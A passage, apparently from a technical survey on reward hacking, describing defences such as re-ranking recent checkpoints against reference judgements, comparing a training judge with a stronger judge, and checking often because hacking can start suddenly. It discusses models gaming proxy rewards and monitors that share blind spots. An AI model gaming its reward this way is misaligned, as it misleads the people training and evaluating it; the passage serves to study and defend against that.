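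Re-ranking during training guards against this. The evaluator adds recent checkpoints to the ranked set, obtains new reference judgements for them, and stops training if the candidate reward function's ordering no longer agrees with those judgements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar for language models. Every 20 training steps, it scores the current model's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's. The stronger judge can be wrong too, and if it misses the same faults as the training judge, the gap stays small while the answers get worse.

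The checks also have to be frequent. Skalse and colleagues note that hacking can begin suddenly, with the true return rising alongside the proxy for a while and then collapsing. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 20 rounds eliminated almost all correct answers, so an evaluator who checked only at the end would have found the problem too late to stop it.
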